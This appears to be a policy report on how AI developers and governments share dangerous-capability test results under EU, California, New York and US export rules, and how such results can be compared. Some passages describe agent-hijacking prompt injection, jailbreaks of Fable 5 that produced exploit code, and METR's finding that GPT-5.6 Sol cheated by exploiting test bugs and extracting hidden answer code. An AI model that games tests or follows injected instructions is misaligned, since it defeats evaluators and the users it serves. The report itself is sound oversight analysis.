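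Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, what developers did with those evaluators' advice, and monitoring after release. None of the published descriptions mentions a request for a particular dangerous result. The requests therefore show that the Commission will use its power to demand answers, but they don't yet show how it would handle a finding like A's.

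### California's confidential channel

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as one involving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.

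These summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. But A's trial measured what outsiders could do with the model, so its result probably doesn't belong in a summary about internal use. A might still mention that some of its own staff can use the version without safeguards, since one of them could misuse it.

SB 53 instead requires A to summarize the trial in a public report when it deploys the model. A may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require A to send the full version to any state office, although the Attorney General could presumably demand it in an investigation.

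Giving the model to CAISI for testing doesn't count as deployment. Giving it to a power company so the company can strengthen its defenses may well count, so A could have to publish the report before releasing the model to the public.

A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm that has already happened and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. A test score of 30 out of 100 doesn't qualify. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government after weighing the security risks. The law doesn't provide for sending them to other developers.

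A's employees who are responsible for handling such risks may report separately to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that A is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A may not use a contract to stop them. A's confidentiality agreement with B should state this, or employees may assume that it forbids such reports.

### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

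New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

California's public-records exemption doesn't protect a copy of a report that A files with New York or Illinois. Even without a special exemption, New York's general records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and material that could endanger someone's life or safety. Illinois protects commercial information if the company claimed confidentiality when supplying it and disclosure would cause competitive harm. A should therefore mark each filing as confidential and have its lawyers check whether the two states' AI laws offer stronger protection.

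The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could replace much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would bring the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws under federal law. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the reviewers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk."

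Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would expand incident reporting. By early December there was no public sign of a committee vote, and the bill dies on 3 January unless Congress passes it before then. A should plan its April release around the state laws.

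### Whether a duty to report discourages sharing

A legal duty to report covers companies that would not do so voluntarily. The California Legislature gave this reason in SB 53, finding that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The EU's requests support the argument because they reached Chinese companies that the Frontier Model Forum's channel doesn't include. In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called for mandatory incident reporting in the United States.

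The Frontier Model Forum replies that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if sharing triggers reporting duties. It also thinks that near-misses and other early warnings usually belong in voluntary channels, because broad reporting rules would overwhelm regulators with minor reports.

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 makes a message to a rival reportable in itself, but it can still have legal consequences. Suppose B already sells a model similar to the one A tested. Under the code, B must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risk acceptable no longer holds. A's warning could easily give B those grounds, so B's lawyers may prefer not to receive it. B would also have to decide whether it may repeat A's figures to the AI Office, since the forum's nine permitted uses don't clearly cover that. A can avoid the second problem by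 giving permission in the message.

The sender takes a risk too. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own safety framework. If A tells B that A's model crossed a threshold, and A then releases the model without the safeguards its framework requires, the message is time-stamped evidence against A. A cautious lawyer might therefore cut the statement that the model crossed the threshold, which is the part B needs first.

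Supporters of mandatory reporting can reply that A's real exposure comes from breaking its framework, which the trial records would prove anyway. This reply is convincing when the result is clear, but less so when the tests "could not rule out" a danger, because a researcher's hurried guess in a private message may look like a firm conclusion two years later.

Cooperating with a regulator can also reduce a company's legal burden. Nemko Digital reports that the Commission left some developers out of its safety requests because it was already in close dialogue with them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the copyright requests went to companies that had not joined such talks. This gives companies a reason to talk to regulators, though it doesn't encourage them to talk to each other.

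There is little evidence on how much a legal duty to report would deter sharing. The Frontier Model Forum cites no example of a withheld message, and without published counts of messages, outsiders cannot tell whether its members became more guarded after SB 53 took effect.

Whether a reporting law leaves developers better informed depends on what the regulator does with the reports. In an invented case, six companies each send the others five findings a year, and four companies outside the group send none. A new law then requires two reports a year from each of the ten, but the six grow cautious and send each other only three findings each. The regulator gains 20 reports a year, and the companies lose 12 warnings. If the regulator keeps the reports to itself, developers know less than before. If it promptly turns half of them into warnings to all ten companies, the four outsiders are much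 better off and the six lose little.

Lawmakers could reduce the deterrent by restricting what enforcers may do with voluntary messages. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share threat indicators with the federal government and bars agencies from using those indicators to regulate the companies' lawful activities. American aviation has had stronger protection since 1976. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally may not use a report to punish a pilot unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Aircraft operators must still report accidents separately.

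A similar rule for AI seems better than choosing between mandatory and voluntary systems. The test result would determine whether a company had to report, even if it had already told someone else, and enforcers could not use the voluntary message as evidence. They would still need access to the underlying test records. Otherwise, a company could shield a damaging result from enforcers by sending it to a rival.

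### Developer A's filings

The table assumes that A has signed the EU code, is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and releases its model in both places in late April.

| Recipient | When | What it would receive | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | By release; up to 15 business days later if the office agrees and has an interim report | The scores, method, task sheet and at least five samples, with only national security redactions | Article 78 |
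| California's Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly | Perhaps a line on staff access to the version without safeguards | Staff who need to know; exempt from public-records law |
| The public, under SB 53 | By release | A summary of the trial and its result, with reasons for any redactions | None |
| New York and Illinois | After any event that meets the state's definition of a reportable incident | An incident report | State law; A's lawyers should check before filing |
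| A federal body under the FRONTIER Act | Never, unless Congress passes the bill | Nothing | None |

These reports would arrive too late to help B, which plans to release its model about three weeks before A does. A's voluntary message of 9 December is the only warning in this example that gives B time to repeat the trial.

The AI Office could still use the two Model Reports together. It should have both by the end of April, and may notice that B never tested novices on laboratory work. It could then send B a request for information about such tests without mentioning A.

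A should prepare all its filings from one dated record of the trial. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If A tells the AI Office that 30 people in 100 finished the task but reports only "limited" help in its public summary, it will have trouble explaining the difference.

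## Sharing findings between allied governments

A government that has no agreement with developer A depends on an ally, most likely the United States or Britain, to tell it about the trial before the model goes on sale. Sharing the finding requires a series of permissions. Since the summer of 2026, it has also depended on whether US officials treat access to a model as an export.

### The 2024 memorandum and the first joint tests

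On 1 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing. Under it, their safety institutes, which later became CAISI and UK AISI, would share information about the abilities and risks of advanced models, look into exchanging staff, and jointly test at least one publicly available model. Like most such memoranda, it was a statement of intent, and either government could stop sharing at any time.

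The two institutes' first joint test before a release covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of its safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before the model came out in October 2024 and published a report on 19 November. A second report, on OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December and covered the same subjects except safeguards.

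The o1 report shows why a third country would want to see both institutes' work. The US institute found that o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best other model it tested. The UK institute used a different set of 47 challenges and found that o1 solved 36 percent of those it rated "apprentice" level, compared with 46 percent for the best other model. An official who read only the US results would have thought o1 a clear advance at hacking, while the UK results alone might have suggested a step back. The next section covers how testers can make such results comparable.

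Neither report contained much that an attacker could use. The published biology results concerned ordinary research skills, such as working with DNA sequences. The Sonnet report disclosed that publicly known jailbreaks had mostly defeated the model's built-in safeguards, but it didn't print the prompts. The reports also give little indication whether either institute saw the other's private questions or transcripts. They are good evidence that two governments can test an unreleased model side by side, but they do little to show that one would give the other a dangerous transcript.

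The two teams worked more closely on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that an AI agent will read. In January 2025 the US institute reported that the strongest known attack had worked 11 percent of the time in its test. After a joint exercise with the British team, the strongest new attack worked 81 percent of the time, so pooling expertise evidently exposed a weakness that the standard test had missed.

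### How CAISI and UK AISI work together now

In a September 2025 technology agreement, the US and UK named the two institutes as partners and again promised to exchange staff. In December, the US suspended talks on carrying out the agreement because of trade disputes. The institutes have mostly worked in parallel, each under its own contracts with developers, and they appear to have published no joint report on a named unreleased model since the one on o1.

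In autumn 2026 the White House interrupted UK AISI's pre-release testing of American models. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, although it gave comparable American organizations access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This could have been Anthropic's own decision, since UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time. But on 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

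Britain regained access in October, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced on 12 October that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico report and the first news of the reversal. UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer, since the start of September. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When a reporter asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan answered that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

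The American argument for going first has some merit, because if a model can find flaws in US government networks, each additional team that holds it before the repairs is a risk. But the delay also hurts the United States. The Next Web quotes Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, who called the withholding a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. A sensible compromise would be to give American testers a fixed head start of a week or two, so that the British could plan around it.

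On 1 December UK AISI published a result that allied governments could use at once, without asking permission. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had no safeguards and faced no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave them a better start than the designers intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, told organizations to revisit their risk assessments, and defenders in Japan or Canada could read that warning the same day. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI plans to run the test on other companies' models.

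### The international network's exercises

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States held the first meeting of a network of government AI institutes. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its first three joint exercises did not cover biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

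| Exercise | Who led | What they tested | Nearest it came to weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | General knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages, on Meta's Llama 3.1 | Nothing relevant |
| Early 2025 | Singapore and Japan | Whether Mistral Large and Gemma 2 kept their safeguards in ten languages | Requests for help with violent crime |
| Mid-2025 | Singapore on leaks and fraud, Britain on hacking | AI agents that leak data, help with fraud or attack computers | Hacking challenges from public benchmarks |

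The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, and the hacking challenges in the third were also public. Members could therefore compare every question and answer without a developer's consent or a security clearance. The network has no common agreement on handling secret material, so a test with real weapons content would have to meet ten sets of secrecy rules or exclude some members.

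The exercises make later sharing easier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running tests. If UK AISI sends a partner a set of harmless questions in that format, the partner can probably run them with little extra work. Individual allies will probably share Developer A's trial with each other rather than through the network as a whole.

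### Originator control

Intelligence services developed originator control to protect their sources. An agency will share a report with an ally more readily if it knows the ally won't pass it to a third country, a court or a journalist. The same promise can cover test results. When CAISI sends UK AISI a note about developer A, the note may have two originators, because the scores came from A and the comments came from CAISI.

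A British case tested how firm this promise is. Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay, sought documents about his treatment. The foreign secretary objected to publishing seven paragraphs that summarized American intelligence reports, arguing that the United States might share less in future. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered their publication, largely because an American court had already made similar facts public. The judges took the control principle seriously but did not treat it as absolute. In 2013 Parliament passed a law that stopped courts from ordering the disclosure of sensitive information in this kind of case.

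Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, an official commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure of confidential information that Britain obtained from another state. This provision would cover a note from CAISI, but not the same note if developer A had sent it directly to UK AISI. Developer A should therefore rely on its own written terms rather than assume that the protections for allied intelligence apply.

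US officials may classify information that a foreign government gives them in confidence, and the 2009 order on classification presumes that its unauthorized release would harm national security. If UK AISI sends CAISI an unclassified assessment of A's model in confidence, CAISI could therefore end up with a copy that it may not show to A's own engineers. A can avoid this by asking UK AISI to send the assessment to A before, or at the same time as, sending it to CAISI.

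Originator control lets each party that passes on a finding block further sharing. A company might refuse to let a warning go to a country where it was about to sign a large contract, and no one further along would know why the warning had stopped. To reduce this risk, the originator could agree in advance that the verdict may go to named governments after, say, ten days unless it objects in writing. Sharing the method and the transcripts would still require its express consent.

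### Secrecy agreements and nuclear data

Allies that exchange classified material usually sign an agreement on protecting it. The United States and Britain have had one since 1961, and Britain and Japan signed theirs in 2013. Each government typically promises to guard the other's secrets as carefully as its own, use them only for the agreed purpose, show them only to cleared people who need them, and get written consent before passing them on. These agreements don't require either government to share anything.

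Developer A's biological trial is unclassified, so these agreements don't cover it unless a government puts the result into a classified report. UK AISI and Japan's institute would need separate written terms to share a file that is hazardous but unclassified. Even for classified material, countries' classification levels don't always match. Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014, but the United States still uses one, so staff have to agree on how to handle American Confidential material.

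Stricter rules apply to nuclear findings. The Atomic Energy Act allows the United States to give Restricted Data (discussed in an earlier section) to another country only under a special agreement. In 1958 Congress allowed the exchange of weapon-design information with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. Britain met this condition, and the two governments signed their Mutual Defence Agreement that July. In 2024 they extended it indefinitely.

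The agreement limits the purposes for which information may be exchanged. One permitted purpose is assessing what potential enemies could do with nuclear weapons, while the wider exchange of design secrets is meant to improve the recipient's own weapons. Testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist seems closer to the first purpose, and government lawyers would have to decide how much design detail could be shared for it.

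These exchanges run mainly between the defence ministries and weapons laboratories, so UK AISI can't settle the matter by calling CAISI. If the Energy Department decides that A's physicist has produced Restricted Data, it could raise the file with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. A could not send the file to UK AISI, and Britain would need American permission to pass it to Japan.

### When sharing counts as an export

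Under the US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, a company exports controlled technology when it emails the technology to London. Showing the technology to a foreigner in California also counts as an export, unless that person has permanent residence or certain other protected status. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to the person's home country. If UK AISI receives controlled technology and shows it to an Indian colleague in London, that may be a deemed reexport, which the United States also regulates.

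Most technology needs no export licence for Britain. The rules for chemical and biological technology are looser for members of the Australia Group, which coordinates its members' export controls on such goods and includes both Britain and Japan. A can send its public scores to any country. As with the bird flu papers, the exemption for published research may not cover what A withholds, so a lawyer should review the transcripts and the sentence linking the task to a weapon.

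Access to a model is harder to classify. In opinions since 2009, BIS had generally treated remote use of someone else's computers as a service, not an export. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the government dropped it that May. A developer that let British testers query a model on its own servers could therefore reasonably assume it was not exporting anything.

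### The 18 days in June 2026

That assumption failed on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had released these two versions of one model three days earlier, Fable 5 with strong safeguards for the public and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards for approved partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

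| Date in 2026 | What happened | Access outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5 for the public |
| 12 June | Commerce orders the suspension | None, and none for Americans either |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organizations use Mythos 5 | Anthropic and the listed organizations may again give their foreign staff access |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | Legal again |
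| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Fable 5 worldwide; Anthropic still negotiating Mythos 5 for foreign partners |

The controls lasted 18 days and the public shutdown 19, because Anthropic restored access on the day after Commerce lifted them.

The order began with a hazardous finding that had passed between companies and the government. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to get it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Amazon's chief executive reported this to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On the day of the order, the government had given Anthropic only spoken evidence, and the company had to work out which report had prompted the order.

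*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and that each could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the finding was real but not specific to Fable 5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised this concern with it.

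Commerce used its export control powers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. The government did not publish the June order, but Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a later government letter, dated 30 June, that removed the licence requirement for exports, reexports and transfers within a country, including deemed exports. Commerce had evidently imposed that requirement on two named models by writing to one company. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the regulations, gives Commerce wide discretion.

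Whether the regulations apply is still unsettled. Hoefer asks whether the export was supposed to be the weights (which stayed on Anthropic's servers), the model's answer to each question, or the ability itself. The order ended before any court ruled, so the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Four days before the order, the head of its red team described "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of the model, according to The Stack. This may have been a more serious finding than Amazon's, because a universal jailbreak would get the model to help with a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with UK AISI having made progress towards one.

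As written, the order applied to British testers, since they are foreign nationals, and no public exception for allied governments is known. It is not publicly known whether UK AISI had tests under way on 12 June. During the suspension, Anthropic built a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this repair. Anthropic's account of the repair doesn't mention UK AISI, which had reported progress against the earlier safeguards, so UK AISI may not have helped check the new ones.

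Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended that offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order lasted 18 days, but the EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, about three months after the offer. By then, Anthropic had released its successor.

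The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including work to find and fix security problems, according to DW. Anthropic also promised US agencies, but not allied governments, earlier access to its models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. The episode strengthened the American channel and gave allies a reason to doubt theirs. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that allies began to discuss a future without guaranteed access to the most capable AI.

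### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, after a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. This arrangement is much narrower than the one with Britain. Close allies can share methods and unreleased models because they expect each other to protect them similarly and have other secrets at stake if one side cheats. Between rivals, the same method would help the recipient's own weapons program or its developers. An incident channel suits a message such as "an AI agent from our territory is attacking your power grid, and we did not order it," which is useful even to a government that otherwise distrusts the sender. Rivals have passed on a warning alone before. In March 2024, the United States told Russia that extremists might attack a concert in Moscow, although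 relations were hostile. In a similar message about developer A, the United States might tell Beijing that novices had succeeded at a biological task with a model's help, without identifying the task.

### From developer A to London and Tokyo

Suppose developer A tells UK AISI about its trial, and UK AISI wants to warn Japan's AI Safety Institute because A's model will be on sale in Japan in April. The table marks each consent in this process, and the dates follow the timeline in the section on testing agreements.

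| Step | What moves | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A tells UK AISI, 9 December | The verdict and the scores of 12 and 30 in 100 | A's own, after an export check |
| 2. UK AISI starts testing, 4 January | Access to the model, the task sheet and the marking scheme | A's, and a US licence if any item needs one for Britain or for a tester's nationality |
| 3. UK AISI and CAISI compare results, late January | Each institute's results | A's, in both testing agreements, and each institute's for its own work |
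| 4. UK AISI warns Japan's institute, after 12 February | The scores, an outline of the method and a summary of the British tests | A's for its material, a US agency's for anything its specialist wrote, and any US or British export licence |
| 5. Japan's institute tells the Japanese police | A one-page warning | UK AISI's, which must ask A and the US agency about their parts |

Step 4 is the most likely to cause a delay, because up to three parties own parts of one document. If UK AISI starts asking on 12 February and each of three parties takes two weeks to answer, the warning goes out on 26 February if it asks them all at once, rather than on 26 March if it asks them one after another. UK AISI can save more time by marking every paragraph with its originator, so that it can remove a paragraph whose originator refuses and send the rest. For example, it could remove the American specialist's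 advice to give priority to steps 4 and 7 and still send the scores.

Developer A can give most of its consent in December. It might write: "UK AISI may give the verdict, the scores and the general field to the government AI institutes of Canada, Japan and Australia, for testing and safeguards only. Ask us before sharing anything else." The message should also allow those institutes to warn their own police and health authorities (step 5), because otherwise Japan will have a warning that it can't use.

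If the White House again asks developers to keep new models from UK AISI, step 2 will stop. Step 1 may continue, because the September request, according to press reports, concerned models and not written findings. A could still send the scores, though it would be wise to tell CAISI first.

UK AISI can also help Japan without most of these consents. It can write its own harmless questions about laboratory skills, without drawing on A's task sheet or the American specialist's advice, and give them to Japan's institute. The institute could use them to test A's model as soon as it went on sale, and any other model Japan's citizens use. Japan would learn nothing before the release, but it could share its own results as it liked.

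## Comparing results whose tests cannot be published

Suppose an official in Tokyo receives confidential scores for developer A's model and developer B's model, and must decide which model to examine first. Besides the scores, she needs to know what the participants had to do, what help the comparison group had, and how hard the testers worked to bring out each model's full capabilities. A and B give these details only to a few trusted recipients.

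Even public results are hard to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of a model and a benchmark (a standard question set), only one party had reported a score. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time.

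### Two trials that nobody can rank

After A's warning in December, developer B runs its own trial and gets a result in late February. It writes its own harmless task and gives both groups a recorded laboratory course as well as the internet. The task is finished by 25 people in 100 in the group without B's model and 45 in 100 in the group with it.

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
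|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 12 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 18 points (7 to 29) | 2.5 (1.4 to 4.6) |
| Developer B | 25 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 20 points (7 to 33) | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.7) |

A's model looks more dangerous by the ratio, and B's by the difference. A low score in the comparison group makes a large ratio easier to reach. If everyone with the model had finished, A's ratio would have been 8.3 and B's 4. B's comparison group scored higher because it had better help, but a reader who sees only the four scores can't know that, because an easier task or more able recruits could have produced the same numbers.

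The intervals show how much of each result could be chance. If the developers repeated their trials many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure about 95 percent of the time. For a difference between two groups, the margin on either side is roughly

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who finished and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. For A, that is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100), or about 11 points. For B it is about 13.

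Both intervals lie above zero, so each model probably helps, and each developer has reason to strengthen its safeguards whichever model is worse. B's difference is 2 points larger than A's, but the margin of error on that gap is 17 points, so the results don't establish which model helps more. Shrinking the margin to 2 points would require about 7,200 people in each of the four groups.

The two measures also give very different forecasts for a harder task. If only 1 person in 100 could finish the real task unaided, A's ratio would predict 2.5 successes in 100 with the model, and A's difference would predict 19. There is little evidence for either prediction, so A should send the raw counts for both groups and let recipients calculate what they need.

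### One test with several results

A comparison can fail even when the tester and the tasks stay the same. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

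| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Under the usual scoring rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the cheating attempts counted as successes, it would appear far ahead of both. METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers using the same scoring rule might still get different results. A recipient who got only "11 hours" or only "270 hours" in a confidential message would have no way to notice the problem.

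The results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also vary with the measure used. For the main measure, completing all three core tasks, the ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. For growing cells it was 1.25, just short of the usual standard of evidence. Among people who attended nearly every session, it was 1.28 and met that standard. The later pooled estimate for a typical task was about 1.4. All four figures come from the same 153 people, and a sender could truthfully quote either the lowest or the highest.

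So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Forecasters had expected success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them, close to A's invented scores, but the actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Given how few finished without a model, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of "no detectable difference" is therefore much weaker evidence than the same finding from a trial ten times the size.

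The answer format can also change a ranking. In one test of solving virology laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59 percent when they had to pick a single correct answer. When they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out. The easier format probably hid the newer model's improvement.

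### What a reporting template can show

Developers can describe a test in some detail without revealing its questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for doing this in public reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. For full credit on one criterion, the report must state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test.

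STREAM also allows a developer to leave a sensitive detail out of its report if it gives that detail to an independent party, such as a government institute. The independent party must confirm in the report that it has seen the detail.

When analysts applied the standard to three leading developers' reports from spring 2025, all three reports missed the same seven criteria. None gave example questions, full details of elicitation, or specific results that would prove its conclusions wrong. Example questions and full elicitation details can be hazardous to publish, but a developer can usually say what results would prove its conclusions wrong without helping an attacker.

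STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a clear account of a badly flawed test can get full marks. It covers benchmarks more fully than trials with human participants, for which an appendix gives only preliminary guidance. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, also concerns automated benchmarks. A and B would have to adapt such a template to their trials, perhaps as follows.

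| Item | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | No laboratory training | No laboratory training |
| Help for both groups | Internet, with AI tools blocked | Internet, including AI summaries in search results, and a recorded course |
| Time allowed | Eight weeks | Six weeks |
| Participants' training in using AI | Four hours | None |
| Safeguards | Off | Off |
| What counts as finishing | Three successes in a row | One success |

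Together, these lines explain much of the gap between 12 and 25 without identifying the task. B's participants had more help and an easier pass mark, though less time. The line on help is especially easy to leave out. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes uplift studies as measuring improvement over a "status quo," which both A and B could reasonably claim to have done. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to keep their comparison group free of AI help. A tester who does not block them will compare the model with a slightly weaker model instead of with no AI help.

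### Private test sets and a single tester

A template helps readers see how two tests differ, but it doesn't make their scores directly comparable. An organization that both developers trust, such as UK AISI, could produce comparable scores by writing one set of questions, keeping it secret and running it on both models. Neither developer would then have to show its own questions to the other.

As with cross-testing, however, a developer can see every question sent to a model on its servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, warn that even if a contract forbids the developer to keep the questions, a copy could accidentally end up in later training data. They cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators'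 secrets particularly poorly. A test holder can limit the damage by keeping some questions in reserve, but it then has to write more than it needs.

The test holder should also keep the result for each question, because the same totals can be stronger or weaker evidence that one model has more knowledge. Suppose A's model answers 41 of 50 questions correctly and B's answers 36. If A's model got five questions right that B's got wrong, and the two models had the same result on every other question, chance would produce a split that lopsided only about 6 percent of the time. If instead A's model alone was right on nine questions and B's alone on four, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 27 percent of the time, so the evidence that A's model has more knowledge is considerably weaker.

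One organization could also test both models in a single trial with one comparison group. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 15 finish the task without a model, 33 with A's model and 38 with B's. This would settle the dispute over baselines, because everyone would have the same task and, apart from the model, the same help. But the 5-point gap between the models has a margin of error of 13 points, and reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 700 people in each group.

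Whoever compares the results also has to decide what equal treatment means. Identical prompts may suit one model better than the other. It seems fairer to let each developer suggest prompts for its own model, and then spend the same number of hours testing each model. But developers will have an incentive to suggest weak prompts, so an independent specialist should be free to try others.

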